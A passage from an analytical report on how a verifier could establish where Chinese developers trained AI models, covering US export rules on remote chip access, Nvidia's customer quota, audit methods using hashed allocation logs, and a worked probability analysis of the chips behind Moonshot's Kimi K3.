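|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Customs law, search warrants, company registry | Deliveries, registered owners, anything in the building | Data centers bring in money |
| United States | Licence conditions, threat to stop future chips | Number and type of chips, their location, the customer's identity | No power to search a foreign building |
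| Chip seller | Contract terms, supply, repairs | Serial numbers, share of Chinese customers | Its own interest in sales; resellers |
| Developer's own state | Orders to the developer | Checkpoints, seed, training transcript | China gains little by opening them |
| Treaty body | Whatever its members agree | Potentially all of them | No such body exists |

The host state has the most direct power to obtain the records. Malaysian police can enter a building in Johor, and Malaysian officials can read customs declarations, without asking anyone abroad. Since July 2025 Malaysia has also required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips. The permits should create a record when chips leave lawfully, but they don't show who uses the chips that stay. Host states sometimes act at Washington's request, as Indonesia's police did when they searched the Megaspeed subsidiary.

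The US government can get records more easily from American operators than from foreign ones. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US courts order American providers to hand over data they control abroad, so a court could probably obtain Oracle's customer records in Johor. The US has no such power over a Southeast Asian company like Aolani, where its only leverage is that Aolani needs American chips.

Only China could order a Chinese developer to produce its training records. It has little reason to do so for a foreign verifier, and its Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Records that are stored only in Johor may be easier to get.

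### The US position before November 2026

For most of the past two decades, the US treated cloud computing as outside its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that the rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A chip might need a licence to reach Malaysia, but once it was lawfully there, the operator could rent its computing power to a Chinese customer, and the Bureau had no licence file on that customer.

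In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described the customer rules as a proposal that December and said the department might update them before the end of the year. The department does not appear to have issued a final version. The proposal was aimed at American providers and their resellers, so it would probably not have covered a Malaysian company that had bought its own Nvidia servers.

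The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369–22 on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says the bill would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' use of the internet or cloud services to access items subject to US export rules. On that reading, it would cover Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill more narrowly, as covering computers in the United States. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects companies to need customer checks and documents for individual transactions, which are the records a verifier would want. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the bill was still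 in the Senate in August.

That month the Bureau's enforcement arm began a review of how Chinese AI companies obtained Nvidia chips and computing power through third countries. Caijing, in the article that Wallstreetcn republished, called it the first such review to concentrate on rentals as well as smuggling. Caijing thought most rentals were still lawful, but it listed three exceptions:

- a company on a US blacklist rents controlled computing power without a licence
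- a customer hides its real owner behind a shell company and gives the operator false documents
- someone ships the chips to China

The Chinese company in the hard-drive case might have fallen under the second exception, depending on what its Kuala Lumpur entity told the operator.

### The remote-access rule

Without waiting for the Senate, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule makes the supply of the chip depend on who will use it, but doesn't redefine cloud computing as an export.

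Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it has "knowledge" that the chip will go to a data center providing significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world and covers indirect access. Officials review applications case by case.

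"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. To convert that into chips:

chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

Nvidia lists the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 and a threshold of about 760 chips. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them, which for the B300 and GB300 comes from 4-bit numbers.

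| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |
| GB200 | About 40,000 | About 300 |
| B300 | About 54,000 | About 220 |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | About 200 |

The 2,500 chips in the Johor example would be at least 7.5 times the limit, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would be more than 100 times the limit. The 256-chip lease discussed earlier would fall below it if the chips were B200s, but not if they were B300s, so a verifier again needs the exact model number.

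A developer that stayed under the threshold at one site could still train some models. A run of the size estimated for MiniMax-M3 would take about four months on 333 B200s. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated 4.1 million chip-hours would take about 19 months on 300 GB200s, which is too slow to be useful.

The threshold is low by the standards of earlier US policy. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception that would have let an eligible buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence. The exception was part of a January 2025 rule that the Bureau never enforced and has now withdrawn. However, it covered only companies without a Chinese parent, and it limited purchases rather than use.

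An operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single whole. Two linked halls with 200 B200s each for the same Chinese customer would together exceed the limit, but two unrelated operators with 200 each probably would not.

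It is less clear how to count several small Chinese customers in one building. The Bureau's summary refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, an operator could rent 300 B200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese developers without a licence under this section. If it applies to their combined capacity, the second customer would put the operator over. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

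### What an operator has to know about its tenant

The headquarters and parent test is meant to classify subsidiaries by the location of their ultimate parent. A Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen counts as Chinese, even if all its directors live in Singapore. The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to check whether people in the listed countries have any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers.

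"Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is very likely, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. An operator that rents 2,500 Blackwells to a three-month-old company with no other business can't protect itself by not asking who is paying. But an operator that asks, is given convincing false papers and has no other warning may not have knowledge, so shell companies remain useful to a developer that wants to hide.

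The duty continues after the chips arrive. If an operator first serves a bank and later assigns the same chips to a Chinese developer, a licence requirement can apply to that change of use. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original export. This gives operators a reason to record when each large customer starts and stops, which can help a verifier.

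The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that select products in an online shop or videos on a social network. ByteDance could reasonably say that some of its chips recommend TikTok videos. To rely on that claim, an operator would have to know what kind of job was running, and cloud companies usually avoid finding out. The exemption may therefore give operators more reason than the licence requirement does to classify their customers' workloads. A developer could also use the exemption to give an innocent description of capacity that it partly uses for training.

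### The five named countries

Under a separate requirement, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, whoever will use them. A Malaysian operator therefore needs one for new Blackwells even if its only customer is a bank in Bangkok. The Bureau considers these five countries to have a higher risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others.

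Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can still send chips to its own site in Johor without a licence, but section 744.24 applies if that site will give a Chinese customer more than 12 million TPP.

Only the worldwide control applies to Tencent's deal in Japan, because Japan is not one of the five countries. In Malaysia, both requirements can apply to the same shipment. There should be a government record of new chips there even when the rental is below the threshold.

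### Licence files, reports and other records

The rule's duties produce different documents:

- **Licence applications.** These normally identify the chips, their quantity, the recipient, the end user and the intended use. They exist only if someone applies.
- **Reports on exempt shipments.** The exporter files these when it sends chips to a US-headquartered company in one of the five countries. They are a condition of the exemption and don't apply to every rental.
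- **Customer checks.** Operators and exporters have to investigate ownership and control to comply. The results can stay in their own files.
- **Transaction documents.** Export regulations generally require parties to keep contracts, invoices and similar papers for five years, whether or not they needed a licence.

All these documents help connect chips with a site, a tenant and a real user, but they help little with the later links in the chain. The rule's summary includes nothing about scheduler logs, power readings or checkpoint hashes, so an operator could comply fully and still have no evidence of which model its customer trained.

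US law also keeps licence applications confidential. A government verifier might be able to read the file on the Johor chips, but an outside group such as Unemployment Labs could do so only if one of the companies released it.

Licences can set stricter conditions. The January 2026 policy on H200s for China requires applicants to certify that they meet its conditions and to supply supporting data (Federal Register, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that recipients must also vet their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The Bureau could add allocation logs or sealed checkpoint hashes to the conditions for an overseas rental, but nothing published suggests that it has.

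### Rentals that began before the rule

An operator that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The stated penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions", which would hurt an operator that needs new chips but matter less to one that plans to run its existing servers until they wear out.

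Applications under this provision could be unusually valuable to a verifier, because an operator would have to disclose its Chinese customer and its chips to the US government to continue a lease from 2025. If Aolani applied for a licence for ByteDance, for example, a verifier might learn from the application how much of the planned cluster actually existed. The verifier would still learn nothing from it about a customer who had already left.

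Operators may hesitate to release records because the legality of old rentals is in dispute. Wiley's lawyers write that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access before November. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". The disagreement is probably about what it means for a chip to be "for" a Chinese company. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) dates the licence requirement for chips destined for companies with a Chinese parent to November 2023. If a Malaysian operator bought 2,500 chips in 2025 to fill a single contract with a Shenzhen developer, US officials could argue that the chips were for that developer all along. The operator could reply that it owned the chips and sold only a service, which the 2009 advice allowed.

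The operator has a stronger case if it bought the chips for general use and later found a Chinese customer than if the customer chose the hardware, financed it and had sole use of it for five years. Contracts of the second kind will probably be harder for a verifier to obtain, but they are also the most likely to explain a large training run.

In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told genuine data-center operators that they didn't have to stop using chips they already had. It also pointed companies to a procedure for voluntarily disclosing possible violations. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) interprets that reference as a possible sign of tougher enforcement. Voluntary disclosure can reduce a penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid one.

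### Enforcement and the reactions to the rule

The Bureau can refuse chips to a foreign operator far more easily than it can inspect one. In the Megaspeed case, the blacklisting came at least 22 months after the inquiry began. A training run can finish in 75 days, so if other cases are as slow as Megaspeed's, US officials will mostly be reconstructing rentals after the fact.

Washington is trying to make host governments help with enforcement. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. A host government might respond by demanding better customer records, but it might also prefer not to find violations that would bring those penalties. An official statement from Malaysia that everything is in order would therefore need support from serial numbers and logs.

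Companies have reacted faster than governments. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report in which two unnamed people described new limits on sales to neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power. They said sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds if any of the capacity would go to Chinese customers. Since the rule took effect, thousands of B300s have come up for resale, many of them meant for data centers serving Chinese firms. This suggests the rule is already reducing new rentals without many inspections.

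John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule for closing a loophole that China had used for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China threatened countermeasures, which could make records harder to obtain if, for example, Beijing told developers not to answer questions from foreign operators. Some of the legal means may already exist. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) discusses a different US rule, which covers companies owned by blacklisted ones. It warns that China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and European privacy law may prohibit collecting the ownership data that the US demands. The same conflict could arise with the ownership checks for rentals.

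### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

Five people told the Financial Times about Nvidia's quota, which predates the rule and requires its cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. The quota covers only new contracts, and Nvidia passed it on by word of mouth, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the quota. The Financial Times's sources said it applied worldwide and that Nvidia's sales and regional teams monitored it, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026) (roughly, "Nvidia obliged data centers to sell at least 51% of services to non-Chinese customers").

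An operator with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit, but only about 330 under the US rule without a licence. Nvidia's limit is stricter than the rule only for operators with fewer than about 680 B200s, because 49% of their chips is less than the rule's threshold.

To check the percentage, Nvidia would have to ask each partner who its customers are. If Nvidia kept the answers, it could be a useful source for a verifier. But a spoken instruction leaves few written records, and the 51% has no public definition, so it could refer to revenue, chips or chip-hours. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) reports that it is uncertain whether the 51% is even mandatory, and that Asian operators have warned of commercial difficulties.

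Nvidia can enforce its demands by withholding chips, updates and repairs. Its ban on sales to Megaspeed shows how weak that power is, since more than 17,000 GB300s still reached Megaspeed a few months later. Nvidia also earns money from the operators it is supposed to police. A verifier should treat Nvidia's serial numbers as good evidence of what it sold, but its assurances about customers as much weaker.

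### Whether restrictions make honest disclosure less likely

The objection to restricting rentals is that developers and operators will stop disclosing them. A verifier would then lose access to the lease and logs, and the chance to visit, and some developers would switch to smuggled chips at home. The reaction of Nvidia's sellers makes this more plausible, because an operator that discloses a rental of 200 B200s to a Chinese start-up could lose its supplier, even though the rental may need no licence under section 744.24. Even lawful renters therefore now have a reason to hide their rentals. Downing was already reporting a surge in black-market prices for B300 racks in early November, which fits rising demand for chips inside China, though a supply shortage could have the same effect.

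Supporters of licensing can reply that when renting needed no licence, it produced few records to disclose. Before November, a Chinese developer could rent 2,500 Blackwells in Johor without any government learning its name. A licence application records the customer, site and chips before training begins, when the developer doesn't yet know which of its models a verifier will ask about. The application is therefore much better evidence than a lease that appears after an accusation.

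Both arguments can be right about different rentals. A developer that rented with a licence loses little by confirming the rental, while one that rented without a required licence has a strong reason to deny it. The net effect depends on how many licences the Bureau grants, and there are no published figures yet. If sellers continue to refuse all Chinese customers, there will be few licensed rentals, so the new files will be nearly empty.

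The rule also changes how much a verifier should learn from a developer's answer. Suppose that before the rule, 80% of developers that had rented chips would have said so, and 30% of those that had used other hardware would have falsely claimed a rental. Under the rule, claiming an unlicensed rental means admitting to possible wrongdoing, so suppose the figures fall to 20% and 2%. Starting from the earlier 60%, the probability of rental would be:

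| | Developer says it rented | Developer says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 80% | 30% |
| Under the rule | 94% | 55% |

The percentages are invented, but the direction of the change is probably right. Fewer developers will volunteer that they rent compute overseas, and the claims of those that do will be more believable. A developer's silence becomes almost no evidence that it has chips at home, because an honest renter now also has a good reason to keep quiet.

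This applies only to training after 19 November 2026. A developer with undeclared chips can still claim that it trained an earlier model on rented ones, and it has a new reason to backdate a later run to before the rule. The verifier should therefore date training runs from records that neither the developer nor the operator could have changed.

Governments could also reward openness. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* set up a programme to preapprove trusted foreign data centers to receive advanced chips more quickly. If preapproval required operators to preserve their allocation logs and accept unannounced visits, they would benefit from keeping evidence. This would probably work better on a company that expands every year than on one that already has all the chips it wants.

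### Protecting trade secrets

Even a developer that has broken no rules may refuse to share its files, because checkpoints contain the model itself and the training transcript reveals how the developer built it. The operator also has other customers, whose names and workloads the verifier has no need to know.

A neutral auditor could read the records on site and give the verifier only the answers to questions agreed in advance. For the Johor example, three would cover most of what matters:

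1. Did one tenant have at least 2,500 chips of the stated model from 15 February to 30 April?
2. Did anyone else have the same chips during that time?
3. Do the checkpoints saved in the building lead to the released weights?

The verifier would receive three yes-or-no answers and the auditor's description of how it checked them. The auditor could identify tenants by code instead of name and still see whether the operator had sold a chip twice. To answer the third question, the auditor would need a secure cluster like the one Shavit proposes, where it could re-run parts of the training without removing any files.

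Both sides would have to accept the auditor. A firm that depends on Nvidia or the operator for business is a poor choice, and so is one that either government could easily pressure. An auditor with an American office might receive a US court order for its notes. The auditor could limit that risk by keeping as little as possible.

Sealed records help with this. Each evening, the operator could write one entry for each of the site's 3,000 chips, with the chip's serial number and its tenant's code. It would add a long random number to each entry and hash the result. It would then hash these hashes in pairs and repeat this with the results until one hash remained. The operator would send that final hash to the auditor and keep everything else.

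If a question arose months later, the operator could prove what it had written about a single chip by revealing that entry, its random number and 12 other hashes. Twelve are enough because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, and 2¹² is 4,096, more than the 3,000 entries. The auditor would recalculate the final hash and compare it with the one from that evening. A match would show that the operator hadn't changed the entry, and the other 2,999 would remain secret. The random numbers are needed because the list of possible tenants is short. Without them, an outsider who knew a chip's serial number could try each tenant's code until the hash matched.

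An operator could record absent chips as present every evening for 75 days, and sealing the entries would not show that they were false. The auditor therefore still has to compare some entries with serial numbers checked on site, repair tickets or power readings from the same dates. To check for double use, it would also need to inspect the whole list for the days it sampled, not just one tenant's entries.

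These arrangements protect trade secrets better than they protect against punishment. The operator keeps the full log, which the host state can seize, and even a "yes" to the auditor's first question might expose an unlicensed rental. A confidentiality agreement between companies can't prevent a government from acting on that answer. Only a government promise not to use verification records in export-control cases could remove the fear of punishment, and there is no sign that the US government has offered one.

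## A worked case: the chips behind Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which anyone can download. Their starting values match a GB200 or GB300, and nobody has reported a licence to export either chip to China, so K3 has a mismatch in chip type. Several people have given differing accounts of where Moonshot got its chips.

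The dates of the training run are unknown. If we assume that the main training took 75 days and that Moonshot then spent two months on tuning and tests, the main training ran from early March to mid-May 2026. In that case, Moonshot couldn't have used chips it obtained later for the main training.

### The White House's accusation

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the first public claim about Thailand but published no evidence for it. He posted the claim on X on 22 July, according to the Caijing article on Wallstreetcn. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* quotes him as writing that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models.

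Kratsios made two claims in that sentence but gave a location only for the second. The acquired servers could be in China, which would make them undeclared domestic hardware. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* combines the claims into one, that Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. If that is right, Moonshot would own chips abroad, and K3 would not be a case of rental.

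Kratsios also said that Moonshot had broken US export rules. Renting from an independent Thai operator was generally legal at the time, so that accusation fits a purchase better than a rental, though he may have been speaking loosely. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Kratsios had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, which administers those rules. Kratsios did not name the Thai party. It could be OBON, the Bangkok company in the Super Micro case, but nobody has publicly shown that.

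His claim about the chip type has held up well. He named the GB300 sixteen weeks before Unemployment Labs published a fingerprint that fits it but not a B200 or B300. He probably had real information about Moonshot's hardware. That makes his claim about Thailand somewhat more credible, but the fingerprint would be the same if the GB300s were in China.

Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment on the post, The Next Web reported. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied the next day, crediting China's AI progress to self-reliance and international cooperation and saying China opposed politicizing technology and trade. In the remarks Caijing quoted, he neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand. A sharper Chinese reply in The Standard called on US critics to "respect the facts".

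Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Bureau of Industry and Security had opened a formal investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies were getting advanced US chips. An official told him that talks about blacklisting Moonshot were at an early stage. The threat of blacklisting gave Moonshot a good reason to stay silent regardless of where it had trained K3.

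### Accounts from people close to Moonshot

Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. They confirmed part of Kratsios's post, but the part about Blackwells does not mention Thailand. According to The Next Web, a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia but did not say whether it rented or bought them.

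Other reporting suggests that the chips were in China. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, relays The Information's report that two Chinese firms supplied Moonshot with Blackwells, in eight-chip servers connected across data centers. According to his headline, Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. The reference to import controls would make sense only if chips had entered China.

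The eight-chip servers are a poor match for K3 because they normally hold B200s or B300s. They could still have done other work for the model. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers while developing K3, so it may have used Thai and Chinese sites for different jobs.

### The disputed lease in Qingyang

On 10 November Bloomberg reported on financing documents for a rental inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes the documents, which list 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. Moonshot supposedly agreed in August to rent them for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million a server. Bloomberg put that at roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States.

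Even if the lease is genuine, it doesn't explain K3:

- **Dates.** Moonshot supposedly signed it in August, at least 16 days after releasing the model.
- **Number of chips.** At eight chips a server, it covers 256 chips. Unemployment Labs' best estimate for K3 is 2,000 to 3,000, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000, so the lease covers about a quarter of the lowest figure.
- **Chip type.** A B300 has 148 SMs and K3's starting values match 152.

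The small part of Kimi K2.7-Code that matches a B200 or B300 fits the leased chips better, but this doesn't show that the model is connected to the lease. Unemployment Labs dates the model's release to six weeks before K3, or about 4 June, which is roughly two months before the lease was reportedly signed. Moonshot could have used the same servers under an earlier arrangement, but nobody has reported one.

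The dates do allow a connection with K3.1-Pro, which Moonshot released in November and may have made by training K3 further. Two months on 256 chips would supply about 370,000 chip-hours. The fingerprint couldn't confirm the connection, because K3.1-Pro inherits its starting values from K3.

Moonshot disputes the documents. It says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, Lingmeixin, and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. Lingmeixin is a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank to buy the servers, and pledged the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. A contract with a well-known customer makes such a loan easier to get, so Lingmeixin would have had a motive to invent or exaggerate one, but the bank had good reason to check the contract before lending that much.

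After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing name. Checking for bank payments from Moonshot, or from a company acting for it, would settle which of these happened.

Nvidia told Bloomberg that the firms involved were not its customers and got no support from it. Super Micro said it did no business with them and followed US export rules. Lingmeixin had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, so both statements could be true even if the servers are real.

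### Moonshot's search for chips abroad

Moonshot kept looking for foreign capacity after K3. On 5 November, Tom's Hardware relayed a CNBC report that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center about clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs, mainly for serving users. Hess (2026) noted in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that US law did not restrict such a rental at the time.

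Two weeks later, the new US rule disrupted Moonshot's plans to rent chips overseas. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in an Indonesian data center that week, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese deal, $150 million would rent roughly 1,900 chips, close to the number K3 needed, though the two leases may differ in length.

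These approaches came too late to explain K3. They show Moonshot was willing to rent abroad, but a company with a hidden cluster in China could also want more chips. The people who described K3's training to The Information also said Moonshot was planning a much larger K4.

### Alibaba's 20,000 chips

Bloomberg also reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its largest investors. According to The Next Web, several sources identified them as H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s, but did not deny the arrangement and would not say which chips it had supplied. The chips' location is unclear.

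If they were Hopper chips with 132 SMs, they did not generate K3's starting values, but they could still have done most of the training. Unemployment Labs' estimate works out to about 4.5 million Blackwell chip-hours, or about 11.3 million Hopper chip-hours at ChinaTalk's rate of 2.5 H100s per B200. Alibaba's cluster would supply 480,000 chip-hours a day, enough to finish the run in about 23 days.

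Moonshot could therefore have generated the starting values on a few GB300s and trained mainly on Alibaba's chips. It seems more likely that Moonshot did the main training on the Blackwells and used the Hoppers for experiments, tuning and answering users' requests. Developers usually create a model's starting values on the cluster that will train it, and The Information's sources included Blackwells among the chips used for training. But Bloomberg's report is direct enough to give the first possibility perhaps one chance in three.

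If K3 was trained on Alibaba's chips, those chips could have been rented abroad or undeclared. In April, Pan, Mo and Chen reported that no H200s had yet shipped to China, despite approvals from both governments. Any H200s on the mainland that spring would therefore have been undeclared, while H200s in Malaysia could have been an ordinary rental. If Alibaba instead supplied old H800s in China, they could have been lawful imports, and only the Blackwell chips behind K3 would need explaining.

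### The odds for Thailand and China

Suppose for now that Blackwells did the main training. The verifier can compare two explanations, that Moonshot rented them in Thailand or that it used undeclared ones in China. For each piece of evidence, the verifier estimates how likely it would be under either explanation and divides the first figure by the second. Multiplying the starting odds by all these factors gives the new odds:

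new odds = starting odds × factor 1 × factor 2 × …

Every percentage in this table is assumed.

| Evidence | Chance if rented in Thailand | Chance if undeclared in China | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios says Moonshot accessed GB300s in Thailand | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| A person familiar with Moonshot confirms access through Southeast Asia | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Two Chinese firms reportedly supplied eight-chip Blackwell servers | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |
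| K3's starting values match 152 SMs | 55% | 45% | 1.22 |
| Documents describe a B300 lease in Qingyang | 10% | 15% | 0.67 |
| The run needed an estimated 2,000–3,000 chips | Equal | Equal | 1 |
| Part of K2.7-Code matches 148 SMs | Equal | Equal | 1 |
| Moonshot later looked for chips in Europe and Indonesia | Equal | Equal | 1 |
| All together | | | 1.27 |

Kratsios's claim gets the largest factor, but not a huge one, because a developer that trained at home might have rented Thai chips for other work. The second source adds little, since anyone who already believes Kratsios would expect Moonshot to have such access. The supplier report would count for more if its eight-chip servers fitted the fingerprint. The Qingyang lease suggests only that Moonshot may have had a domestic source of Blackwells by August, which makes it slightly more plausible that it had one earlier.

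Either country could have housed the cluster, so the chip estimate doesn't show which one did. The best estimate comes to 28 to 42 racks of 72 chips each, drawing about 3.4 to 5 megawatts before cooling, which is a small part of either country's data-center capacity.

The earlier starting figures were 60% for rental and 33% for undeclared hardware, or odds of 60 to 33. The 60% covers rentals in every country, so using it for Thailand alone somewhat overstates the chance that the chips were rented there, but nobody has named another country for K3's Blackwells. The next table also shows results for other starting odds and with the most doubtful reports left out in turn. The percentages are the probability of rental, assuming that rental and undeclared hardware are the only two explanations.

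| Assumed starting odds, Thailand to China | Before the evidence | All the evidence | Without the two reports of Southeast Asian access | Without the report of Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 79% | 55% | 88% |
| 60 to 33 | 65% | 70% | 43% | 82% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 56% | 29% | 72% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 30% | 12% | 46% |

With all the evidence, the verifier ends up within six percentage points of the starting figure. The reports largely cancel out, so someone who initially thought rental likely, or suspected smuggling, will still do so. Leaving out one group of reports changes the result much more. Starting from odds of 60 to 33, the result is 43% without the reports of Southeast Asian access and 82% without the report of Chinese suppliers.

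No combination of assumptions in the table puts either explanation above 90%, and the Qingyang lease can't account for K3 under any of them. Even if somebody proved the lease genuine and the verifier lowered its factor from 0.67 to 0.5, the 70% would fall only to 63%.

The verifier then has to allow for the possibility that most of the training ran on Alibaba's chips. If the chance of that is one in three, the probability of rented Blackwells falls from 70% to about 47%, and the probability of undeclared Blackwells in China falls from 30% to 20%. Rented Blackwells in Thailand are still the most likely single explanation, but their probability is slightly below half, and it would be lower still if the verifier also allowed for Blackwells that Moonshot owned abroad or rented in another country.

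### Combinations of sites

Moonshot may also have used both countries in turn. It could have generated the starting values on GB300s in Thailand, trained there for a month, and then copied the model to China, which would have taken only days. It could equally have started on a GB300 rack in China and done nearly all the training in Thailand, and the model would have the same fingerprint.

Training K3 in both countries at once is much less plausible. K3 is larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so ordinary training across two sites would need an even faster link than that model would. The joined data centers in Ferreira's account could have supported this if they were close together, but hardly if one was in Thailand.

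A Thai operator may have rented GB300s to Moonshot in the spring and shipped them to China in the summer. In that case, Kratsios would have been right about both the Thai access and the acquired servers, and K3 would still have relied on rented chips.

### The Thai records that would decide it

If the US government knows which Thai operator Kratsios meant, its name would be the most useful thing it could release. A verifier could then ask that operator for these records:

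1. **Delivery records and serial numbers.** They should show at least 1,000 GB200s or GB300s working at the site by about early March 2026, and preferably 2,000 to 3,000. The server maker's own list should match.
2. **The chip allocation log from March to mid-May.** It should assign those chips to one tenant without long gaps. The customer file, payments or administrator accounts should link that tenant to Moonshot.
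3. **The job's configuration file, in a backup from before 16 July.** It should contain the seed that Unemployment Labs recovered from K3. A later file could belong to K3.1-Pro, which has the same seed.
4. **Storage logs and saved checkpoints.** The logs should show full checkpoints appearing throughout the run, faster than anyone could have copied them in. Moonshot would have to help the verifier follow the checkpoints to the released weights.

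The configuration file would cover only the start of the K3 run, so the allocation log and the checkpoints matter most. If the chips were used only for the first week, the verifier would have to look elsewhere for the rest of the run, starting with Alibaba's cluster.

The operator's electricity bills could rule out the site more quickly, because even the lowest estimate, 1,000 chips running for 75 days, implies about 3 gigawatt-hours of electricity use, excluding cooling.

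Thai authorities could demand all of these records except Moonshot's own files. If the operator still serves Moonshot, an application for a US licence under the November rule could help too, but Moonshot may have left long before the rule took effect.
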